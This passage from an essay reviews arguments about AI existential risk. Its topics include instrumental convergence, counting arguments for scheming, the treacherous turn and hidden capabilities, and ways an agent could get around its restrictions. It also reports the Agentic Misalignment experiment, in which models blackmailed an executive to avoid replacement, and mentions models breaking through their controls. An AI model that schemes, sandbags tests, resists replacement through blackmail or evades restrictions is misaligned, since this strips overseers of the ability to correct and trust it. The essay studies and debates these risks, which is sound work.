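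Turner and his colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. By their definition, even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

Thorstad adds that the theorems describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but with little or no understanding of morality. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can understand what people mean by such a request. It is weaker evidence about how a far more powerful system would act, because an agent can understand ethics without caring about it, like the con artist discussed earlier.

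In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests instrumental convergence by granting an assumption its defenders often make, that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He calls the agent Sia and supposes that she assigns each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others. If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to acquire resources and the other is not to. Three biases appear when she has more options or a series of choices.

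Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, so that value is less likely to be very high or very low than the value of a sure thing. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the probabilities that Sia chooses each one are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes by her present standards, and changing them gives her a third outcome. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

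The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and see tomorrow's, she will probably wait, because one of the many later prizes is likely to be worth more to her. This is the reasoning behind the case with four final states. But the same bias can favour risking death. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either safely end the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Random desires make her more likely to choose roulette.

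Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Pursuing these things has drawbacks, which depend on what the agent wants. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, making herself smarter first will delay the milk. Even the bias towards keeping desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

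However, Gallow's result also depends on how he chose the desires. Someone who wants as many digits of pi as possible prefers every world with more digits to every world with fewer, and extra computers would help in many situations. Random, independent values almost never produce such an orderly preference. Resources will be useful to AI systems more often than they are to Sia if training tends to produce "as much as possible" goals, and less often if it tends to produce goals like fetching milk. Gallow concludes that people need to study what desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.

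### Counting the ways to go wrong

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now will help it achieve whatever it wants. A system that behaves well for honest reasons needs fairly specific goals. Possible schemers therefore outnumber possible non-schemers among the systems that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

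This is a *counting argument*. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect to draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parody of the counting argument. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a neural network to add two four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer the other problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most of the sums wrong. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should memorise the 992 answers and fail at everything else, but such networks learn to solve problems they have never seen.

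The bad solutions are also within reach. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and still produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide a die's possible landings by face, each face has a one-in-six chance, but if we treat every orientation as equally likely, we would expect the die to land balanced on a corner about as often as in any other position.

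The AI researchers Evan Hubinger and Steven Byrnes reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings, because those are what training adjusts, and that simple rules correspond to more of them. Suppose that every program is 20 bits long. A rule that takes 10 bits to write leaves 10 bits free, so 1,024 programs follow it. A rule that takes 18 bits leaves 2 free, so only 4 programs follow it. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks will learn addition. But Byrnes thinks it still favours schemers among systems capable of scheming, because a goal left to chance takes fewer bits to specify than a particular goal such as helpfulness.

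The critics reply that a lottery ticket will probably lose because there are many losing tickets, each as likely to be drawn as the winning one. When some possibilities are far more likely than others, the argument depends on those likelihoods, and counting the possibilities shows little by itself. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about what training favours, and mathematics alone can't settle that. Carlsmith, who welcomed the criticism, regards experiments as the most promising source of evidence about scheming.

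Belrose and Pope then put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Showing that one argument for scheming fails can't justify such a low number, so they also need reasons to think training disfavours scheming. One reason they give is that scheming takes long chains of reasoning, which they think would be hard to carry out inside a network. This reason looks weaker now that companies sell models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

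### Could a better model settle it?

The models so far may have been too crude. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must include to be informative about the argument for extinction risk from AI. They take no position on whether the argument is correct.

They begin with a story in which Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob thinks it will miss because the Moon will move before the rocket arrives. To examine Bob's argument, Alice and Bob need a model in which the Moon moves and the rocket takes time to travel, but it doesn't have to be a perfect model of spaceflight. A diagram with a stationary Moon is useless to them, however precise its measurements. The right model might also require calculus, which people in their world may not have invented yet.

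Kovarik and his colleagues apply the same method to a hypothesis they call *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that rewards teachers for exam results may get better results without educating its students any better. The extinction-level version is that almost any goal people could write down for an AI system would wipe out humanity if the system pursued it far enough. They call this the weak version because it concerns only unlimited optimisation and leaves open whether any real system could come close to that.

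The table gives the four steps of a typical argument for the hypothesis, with the condition that each one places on a model.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include |
|---|---|
| A1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms. | Human concepts that are not basic parts of the model. A model with two actions called "help" and "harm" fails. |
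| A2. An agent with an imperfect goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, because it can use almost anything as a resource. | An environment in which the agent can alter or dismantle virtually everything. |
| A3. Taken to the extreme, the disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. | An outcome that represents human extinction. |
| A4. Restrictions on a powerful enough agent fail, because the world offers many ways around them. | At least one such way around. |

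To illustrate A4, they imagine a robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot could talk a human into acting for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, or rub out the chalk. It could also find a way to manipulate people that its designers never thought of. A model must therefore include other agents that respond to the robot, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are part of the environment, or effects unknown to the designer.

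Kovarik and his colleagues add two general conditions. Whoever builds or chooses the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous proof, the model must also be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly the best.

Solvability conflicts with the other conditions. The real world meets every condition except solvability. Simple decision problems and some kinds of poker are solvable, but they contain no humans to wipe out and nothing to dismantle. The case with four final states is also easy to solve because it has no people in it and its rewards are just numbers attached to states. Any feature that made it more informative about extinction would also make it harder to solve.

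If researchers can't prove the answer, they might look for it by experiment, but that may mean building more and more powerful AI, which increases the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and his colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the dynamics behind extinction from AI, whether or not the risk exists. Their conclusion is conditional, because they have shown only that each condition for an informative model seems to add complexity, not that every such model is too complex to solve. If they are right, the difficulty applies to proofs that AI is safe as well as proofs that it is dangerous, since both need an informative model. The physicists at Los Alamos could calculate a margin of safety because the relevant laws were simple.

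They leave one option, which is to divide the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have done something like this for A1, formalising the idea that leaving out part of what people value can be catastrophic once an AI system makes the best possible use of its resources. If people care about ten things and an agent with a fixed budget gets credit for only nine, it does best by spending nothing on the tenth. Putting the parts back together is difficult because how hard an agent will try to get around a restriction depends on how far its goals differ from ours. A model of restrictions that leaves out goals may therefore miss the most important cases.

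## Does reasoning about superintelligence resemble theology?

Critics who compare arguments about superintelligence to theology often complain that the central words have no meaning or that no observation could count against the conclusion. Others complain that the people involved behave like a religious movement, with prophets, a coming apocalypse and a hope of salvation.

### Angels and the meaning of "intelligence"

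Togelius, who builds AI systems that play and design video games, objects to the words used in the debate about superintelligence. His 2020 essay *How many AGIs can dance on the head of a pin?* compares the debate with medieval discussions of how angels occupy space. Scholastic philosophers seem never to have asked the famous question about angels on a pin in that form, but Thomas Aquinas and others wrote seriously about where angels are. Togelius acknowledges that they were among the foremost thinkers of their time and that rulers listened to them. But people who don't believe in angels will find the discussion pointless however careful it is, and he feels much the same about discussions of superintelligence.

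His reason is that no existing definition of intelligence, including universal intelligence and the g factor, suits the argument. He therefore tries defining intelligence as whatever it takes to make AI. Under this definition, an intelligence explosion looks likely, because a more intelligent system could presumably make better AI.

But making AI takes many people, materials and machines. Togelius borrows from Leonard Read's 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, which argues that nobody knows how to make a pencil, because the knowledge is spread across a vast number of people around the world. AI is much more complicated. When Togelius wrote, the core of the Linux operating system alone had 28 million lines of code, written by about 14,000 developers. Modern chips depend on metals from a few known deposits and on equipment that very few companies can build. So on this definition, intelligence is all of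 civilisation. The intelligence explosion becomes trivially true, since society keeps getting better at making AI and uses AI to do so. Togelius admits that the definition is silly, but says nobody has a better one.

The supply chain is a good reason to doubt that a program could become vastly more capable over a weekend by rewriting its own code. Togelius thinks there is almost certainly a limit to the gains from improving only one layer of the technology, which is close to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. The supply chain is a weaker reason to think the words are meaningless. No pencil company knows how to do everything that goes into a pencil, yet one company can make better pencils than another and drive it out of business. Similarly, an AI system could buy the things it couldn't make itself.

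The comparison with angels also confuses the objection that superintelligence doesn't exist with the objection that the word is meaningless. It is pointless to ask how much space angels take up if there are none, but the sentence "there are no angels" makes sense only if "angel" means something. Likewise, anyone who denies that superintelligence will exist must have some idea of what it would be. Much of the essay makes better sense as a claim that no such systems exist and that nobody has good reason to expect them.

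In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) considers the most defensible definition of AGI he can think of, which is a system that does about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as well as an average professional and at a competitive price. He objects that the important tasks keep changing. Monks once copied books by hand, and checking spelling used to be a job. Machines took over both, so on a literal reading civilisation has already reached AGI several times. A definition limited to the tasks of January 2025 will soon be out of date, and nobody can test one that also covers all future tasks without waiting for decades.

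Statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because the things people buy keep changing. They price a fixed basket of goods and update it from time to time. A dated list of tasks could work the same way, and a forecast about it could be shown to be wrong. Togelius's practical advice to replace "AGI" with the particular abilities people have in mind is still good. He praises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for describing "powerful AI" concretely.

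The risk argument can follow this advice. Suppose that software could break into most computer networks, persuade most people, run a large company and design its own successor, all better than any team of humans, and that it was working towards something people didn't want. This description is meaningful without mentioning intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such software.

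A list of abilities also helps address a doubt that Togelius raised in August 2023, when he suggested that intelligence may be more like funniness than mass. People broadly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, but if the funniest joke you have ever heard scores 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. This is a fair objection to talk of a mind 1,000 times smarter than ours. It has less force against the list, because whether a program can break into a network is a matter of fact.

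### Is the debate about anything that exists?

In April 2023 Togelius asked why nobody fears *Elden Ring*, a popular video game. It takes up about 50 gigabytes, is too complex for anyone to understand completely, can read and write files on its players' computers, and communicates over the internet. It is also full of violence and collapsing civilisations. He asked why it is reasonable to think that some other software might kill us all if it is ridiculous to think that *Elden Ring* will. Someone could answer that dangerous software would have goals, modify itself and spread, but he knew of no AI system that fitted this description better than *Elden Ring*.

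He allowed that someone might be able to make a consistent argument for doom by simply assuming that a hypothetical machine had the right properties, and he compared this to ontological arguments for God. The best-known version defines God as the greatest being anyone can conceive of and holds that a being that exists is greater than one that is only imaginary, so God must exist. A common objection is that nobody can define a thing into existence. The risk argument doesn't try to define a superintelligence into existence. Its definitions describe what one would be like, but its first premise, that people can and probably will build one, needs evidence about technology.

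That evidence has changed a good deal. In 2020 Togelius described AI as software that generated fake fingerprints, played strategy games or wrote erotic fan fiction. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote most of the code its engineers merged, and OpenAI's models had broken through their controls and compromised another company's systems. None of these models is a superintelligence. But when Togelius asked in 2023 which systems could improve themselves or wanted anything, there were few examples to give. People who ask now can examine particular systems and argue about how far each one does these things, which the scholastics could not do with angels.

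Other sceptics say it is too soon to worry. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him we are close to cloning dinosaurs. His objection is about timing rather than meaning, since the idea of a Tyrannosaurus is clear. He adds that the best coding models struggle to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of code that Claude now writes at Anthropic.

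In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared proposing specific safeguards now to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They also quote a reply to the similar view that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to the reply, a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The plan to move to Mars is the better comparison in one respect, because companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

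According to NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, Togelius still calls AGI a convenient fiction and thinks the greater danger is that society will hand so much of its thinking to AI that little room remains for human excellence.

### When good behaviour proves nothing

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) accepts that the risk argument is meaningful and examines how it treats evidence. He says he hopes to "debug" the argument and does not mean to ridicule anyone.

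His comparison starts with the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would permit suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire, unseen by anyone. He argued that the suffering doesn't seem to serve any purpose, so it probably doesn't, which is evidence against such a God. *Sceptical theists* reject the step from "doesn't seem to" to "probably doesn't". They say humans know too little about what goods are possible to judge whether God has a reason.

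Now suppose that engineers test an advanced AI system for safety many times in a sealed simulation and release it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom's reply is the *treacherous turn*, a form of the scheming discussed earlier. A clever enough AI with bad goals would behave well to get itself released, then act on its goals once nobody could stop it. Danaher thinks the two replies have the same structure.

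| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | God exists | A superintelligent AI could be disastrous |
| Apparent evidence against it | Suffering that seems pointless | An AI that seems safe in tests |
| Why the evidence fails | God may have reasons beyond human understanding | The AI may have plans beyond human understanding |

Critics of sceptical theism say its reasoning would also undermine ordinary moral judgements. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding and close to death. You should obviously help. But if you have no idea whether terrible suffering serves a greater good, you also have no idea whether helping will do more harm than good.

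Danaher sees a similar problem with the treacherous turn. Bostrom thinks an AI might hide its abilities as well as its goals, by failing hard tests on purpose. If so, a dangerous AI might already exist. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, which might be hiding what they can do. One response is that this is absurd, so something must be wrong with Bostrom's idea. On this view, it resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which we sensibly ignore in daily life. Another response is that Bostrom is right and hasn't gone far enough, in which case people should stop all AI research and hope that they aren't already too late. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses, but he wants both sides to say how likely a possibility has to be before it deserves attention.

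He also points out an important limit to the comparison. Belief in God is a belief about the whole of reality, so doubts about God's reasons can spread to almost everything. Suspicion of clever machines affects only what we conclude about machines, so we can still trust our friends and expect the sun to rise.

Passing a test is no evidence that a system is safe if a misaligned system would be certain to pass too. Suppose engineers initially think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and that a safe system would pass every test. The odds of misalignment are then 1 to 9. Each time the system passes, the engineers should multiply those odds by the chance that a misaligned system would have passed. If that chance is 100%, the odds stay at 1 to 9.

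| Chance that a misaligned system passes each test | Probability of misalignment after 5 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35% | almost zero |
| 99% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The tests are useless only if the system hides its goals perfectly, and even then the probability stays at 10%. Nothing in the treacherous turn justifies treating good behaviour as evidence of bad goals, in the way that conspiracy theorists sometimes treat a lack of evidence as proof of a cover-up. However, the table assumes that the tests are independent. A system that could recognise a test might fool the engineers every time, so they would learn little more from a hundred passes than from one.

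The starting probability also matters. Nobody had to rely on Watson's good behaviour to conclude that it wasn't plotting, because nothing in its design suggested that it could plot. The design of today's large neural networks gives engineers less reassurance, because they don't fully understand how the networks work.

But engineers can investigate an AI in ways that no theologian can investigate God. They can copy it, put the copies in thousands of situations, and examine the calculations inside it. Bostrom expects a clever enough AI to foresee this and disguise its thinking. But he also describes a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought. If the ability to deceive develops gradually, weaker systems should sometimes try it and get caught, and researchers can look for such attempts.

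### Hard to test or impossible to test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. The essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case does not meet this standard. Its three authors have a stake in the answer because they work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. A commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum post objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. But claims about what future machines will do are claims about the world, so observations should bear on them somewhere. The objection would be a good one if the dispute were about pure mathematics.

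In his 2016 Idle Words talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said that AI risk is "like string theory for programmers". String theory is a proposed account of the basic constituents of matter, and testing it directly would probably take energies far beyond any existing particle accelerator. The comparison is more favorable to AI risk than it sounds, because a powerful enough machine could test string theory, but not claims about a God whose reasons are beyond human understanding.

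Whether the treacherous turn can be tested depends on how people state it. "This AI is misaligned and hides it perfectly" can't be refuted by watching the AI before it turns. "Training of this kind tends to produce systems that behave worse when they think nobody is watching" is hard to test, but not impossible. People who defend the first version can answer every reassuring result by saying that the AI wasn't strong enough yet. To avoid this, they need to say in advance how strong an AI would have to be, or what we should see in weaker systems.

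Predictions of extinction differ from religious hope because experience could prove them wrong. The philosopher John Hick defended belief in God against the charge that nobody could check it, arguing that believers will find out after death if they are right. If they are wrong, they will never know. Nobody would survive to confirm a prediction of extinction, but if it is wrong, people may one day live safely alongside superintelligent machines and know that it was wrong, although waiting to find out would be a dangerous way to test it.

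### Prophets and apocalypse

Cegłowski also complained about the culture around AI risk. In the Idle Words talk, he said, "What it really is is a form of religion," and agreed with people who call belief in the singularity, a point when runaway technological progress transforms the world, the "nerd Apocalypse".

Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine strangers in funny robes coming to the door and saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, you can't find anything wrong with their arguments. But you also notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude from everything you know about the world that they belong to a cult. He calls this second way of judging the "outside view" and recommends it especially to people who, like him, are easily persuaded. He took the lesson partly from an essay by Scott Alexander, now one of the best-known defenders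 of the risk argument. As a young man, Alexander read one crackpot history after another and believed each in turn, until he noticed that they contradicted each other.

Scholars have studied the religious parallels in more detail. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) argues that popular writers on robotics, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, promise much the same things as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, a perfect world replaces a flawed one and its inhabitants receive new bodies, which are digital in the robotics version. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who say online that an algorithm has "blessed" them. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) describes the singularity as a fusion of religion and love of technology, and repeats the joke that it is "the rapture of the geeks".

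Recent critics who compare reasoning about superintelligence to religion often target Yudkowsky. Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, calls his book with Soares the "AI Doomer Bible". In a 2022 satire, Togelius invented a cult that awaits a deity called Gai. The cult's "charismatic leader" is more than 99% certain that humanity will cease to exist. Togelius remarks that warlike societies imagined gods of war, while a culture that idolises cleverness imagines a very clever god. Yudkowsky has sometimes invited the comparison. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky announced on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yet Kraus reviews Yudkowsky's book as an argument that depends on open questions, not as a statement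 of faith.

Cegłowski's more practical worry is how such beliefs affect people's priorities. In a passage that Boing Boing (2016) reproduces, he says that people committed to superintelligence must think AI research matters more than malaria, war or starving children, because the fate of trillions of future beings depends on it. A belief that makes every other problem look trivial deserves extra scrutiny because being wrong about it would do great harm.

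The outside view is a sensible rule for people who can't assess an argument themselves. Many people have predicted the end of the world, and so far all of them have been wrong. But the rule's result depends on which cases we use for comparison. To an outsider, the worry at Los Alamos that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere might have sounded like an ancient prophecy of fire from heaven, yet the physicists were right to do the calculation.

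### The promoters' heaven

Many critics say the same about the people who promote AI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis's hope that AGI will bring "radical abundance" and let humanity colonise the galaxy, and Sam Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started". Lindsay thinks excitement about AGI encourages "faith-based investment" in data centres. If AGI could solve every other scientific problem, building it would be the only problem that mattered. Cegłowski's complaint about how the threat of extinction affects priorities therefore also applies to the promise of paradise.

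The investor Peter Thiel uses religious language openly. According to Lindsay, he warns that fear of AI and of climate change could lead to a global tyranny, which he calls the antichrist, and he names Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg as candidates for the role.

Lindsay also argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and three co-authors. They predict that leaders will be unable to trust even their best intelligence reports, and also that machines will kill with great precision. But these predictions are compatible, since an army can hit exactly what it aims at and still be wrong about who is there. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, partly because he thinks computers can't care about anything. This prediction is as confident as many of those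 he mocks and needs as much support.

### What an idea's origins can show

Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, finds more religious parallels than most critics do, but doesn't think they refute the argument. He is a historian of ideas at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is not a neutral observer. He explains that late medieval theologians distinguished what God does from everything God could do. Some went on to imagine pure power with no tie to virtue, which Moynihan compares to the paperclip maximiser. A century ago, the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that technology was building a planetary brain, whose perfection would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan sees a similar idea in today's accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

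But he thinks extinction is a modern idea, different from apocalypse. In a religious apocalypse, the universe reaches its moral conclusion and justice is done, whereas after human extinction the universe carries on with nobody in it who cares about justice. Some early worries about machines have this secular character. In a sketch George Eliot published in 1879, reproduced in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, the narrator imagines machines that outdo humans without being conscious. He talks about evolution and imagines no salvation.

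The dispute resembles an older one about progress. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope in secular form, so people had no right to call it rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had come to believe in progress partly because the promised end of the world never arrived. In his view, Christianity had taught them to expect history to have a purpose, and when Christianity failed to provide one, they expected too much of progress instead. Moynihan applies this to AI, arguing that a worry can be reasonable even if people attach expectations to it that they inherited from religion.

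The history of the Big Bang shows why resemblance to theology isn't enough to reject an idea. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some scientists disliked the idea because it sounded like Genesis. In 1964 radio astronomers detected faint radiation left over from the early universe, which supported Lemaître's basic idea.

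The origins of a belief matter when we treat other people's agreement as evidence for it. If many researchers fear AI because the story of an apocalypse appeals to them, their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. The same goes for executives who expect AI to bring paradise, especially if they profit from saying so. In both cases, we have more reason to examine the arguments ourselves instead of relying on how many people accept them.

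Moynihan thinks the most damaging part of the religious inheritance is the hope that a well-behaved AGI would bring history to a final, perfect state. People who believe such a state is within reach may be tempted to make rash, permanent decisions. He expects thinking beings to keep revising their values for as long as they exist. He admits that he overreached in a similar way at the end of his own book on extinction, when he wrote about the ultimate triumph of mind over nature.

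## How have predictions made without a theory fared?

When Pinker declined to debate Alexander in front of an audience, he asked whether bets shouldn't be about predictions people can verify. Both sides have made many such predictions, some decades ago, without an accepted theory of intelligence. Their record gives some idea of how far we can trust reasoning about AI from general principles.

### Forecasts about capability

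The oldest forecasts were too optimistic. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built before 2000. Alan Turing expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and Arthur C. Clarke expected the same by 2001. The physicist David Deutsch cited Turing's and Clarke's predictions in an essay posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012), and argued that the field had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years.

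Deutsch was sure that AGI is possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object, and the brain is a physical object. But he thought that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that nobody would understand this ability well enough to program it until philosophers made progress. He thought that treating an AGI as a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas was like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

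Developers have since built their best systems in roughly the way he ridiculed, by training a network to predict text and then rewarding it for correct answers and successful actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released its system's solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which took an average of three hours of computing per question. Some of the proofs may contain errors, but nobody who accepted the comparison with humours would have expected a result like this.

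Deutsch can reply that such systems are still not AGI. In a conversation with Pinker after ChatGPT came out, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he called ChatGPT useful but saw "no sign" of AGI. But if no achievement counts as AGI until a philosopher has explained creativity, no achievement can show that he was wrong. His claim that a creative system cannot also be obedient is easier to check. A model that finds a new proof when asked seems to be both creative and obedient, unless finding proofs is not creative.

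Pinker's forecasts were more specific. According to Alexander, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that language models would become much more intelligent. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus found that the models of the day could not work out how many trophies were on a table with two trophies after someone added a third. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, but Pinker guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

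GPT-4 could add one to two. Alexander also says that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though this still needs independent confirmation. He chose the examples himself, and whether progress has been exponential depends on the measure. But his point holds without the Navier–Stokes example, and Pinker has conceded much of it. According to IT之家, Pinker admits that he underestimated language models and did not foresee how recklessly AI companies would release their products. The second mistake may matter more for the risk argument, since his optimism partly depends on engineers being careful.

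In the conversation with Deutsch, Pinker also doubted that anyone would want a single system that does everything, because specialised machines are more efficient. Deutsch answered that even his washing machine now contains a general-purpose computer, because programming a cheap universal chip costs less than designing a special one. Language models have mostly turned out to be general-purpose too. The same model can write software, translate and do mathematics, although self-driving cars still largely use specialised systems.

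Alexander's 2022 forecast was more accurate than Pinker's or Deutsch's. He had noticed that larger models trained on more data made fewer mistakes, and he expected this to continue. Pinker and Deutsch instead argued from general views about what intelligence is, as did Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine too early. So far, people who extended a trend have predicted capability better than people who reasoned from first principles, whichever conclusion they reached.

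Some forecasts are still open. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, holds that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough to produce superintelligence. Developers have already added much besides scale, so his exact claim may never be cleanly tested. An opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write, published in April 2025. Pinker observed in late November 2026 that the authors' most likely year was six weeks away. However, their median estimates were later than 2027, and in the version where AI kills nearly everyone, it does so in mid-2030. If 2027 passes without the predicted advances, that will count against their timetable for AI progress but will provide little evidence about whether AI will kill nearly everyone.

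### Engines before thermodynamics

The steam engine shows that people can build a machine before they understand it, though Deutsch's argument assumes that they can't do this with general intelligence. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of mines, and in 1769 James Watt patented a much better one. Carnot didn't work out the limit on their efficiency until 1824, and physicists took another generation to complete the theory.

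In modern terms, Carnot's limit is:

greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (T_cold / T_hot)

The temperatures are on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. For an engine with steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the limit on efficiency is about 19%. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work. His engine could therefore have been much more efficient, but he could not have learned this from anything in his workshop. AI developers similarly don't know whether their systems are near a limit or far below one.

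The steam engine shows that people can build a machine without a theory of how it works, but not that AGI is coming. Alchemists also worked for centuries without a theory, and they could never have turned lead into gold with furnaces. Physicists had to understand nuclear fission before anyone could build an atomic bomb. Deutsch might still be right that the last step to AGI requires a theory, as the bomb did, but he needs a reason specific to intelligence.

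The steam engine is also a poor precedent for safety. Boilers burst throughout the nineteenth century. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and more than a thousand people died. Engineers and lawmakers learned from these accidents, and boilers became much safer. People can improve a technology this way only if they survive its worst accidents, and the argument for AI existential risk is about an accident they might not survive.

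### Tests of self-protection

First-principles reasoning has done better on behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro wrote that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources whatever the danger to people. At the time, no AI system could have done most of these things. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human and don't resist being switched off, but they fall outside his claim, which was about sufficiently advanced systems that plan in the real world. He didn't say how advanced a system had to be. Researchers began testing the prediction directly once companies had language models that could plan and use tools.

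*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known experiments, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional company and a goal such as serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was changing its priorities, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail him.

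| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement, the blackmail stopped. Instrumental convergence predicts this, because a model with nothing at stake has no reason to blackmail anyone. But many models also blackmailed the executive when he planned to replace them with a system that had the same goal. An agent that cares only about its goal has no reason to stop such a replacement. In their written reasoning, some models treated being replaced as failing at the goal, although the researchers had tried to rule out that interpretation. The political scientist Yascha Mounk mentions another possible explanation, that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from science fiction in their training data.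 If that is the cause, the behaviour is still dangerous, but it is weak evidence for a law about agents in general.

The scenario was also contrived, since the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

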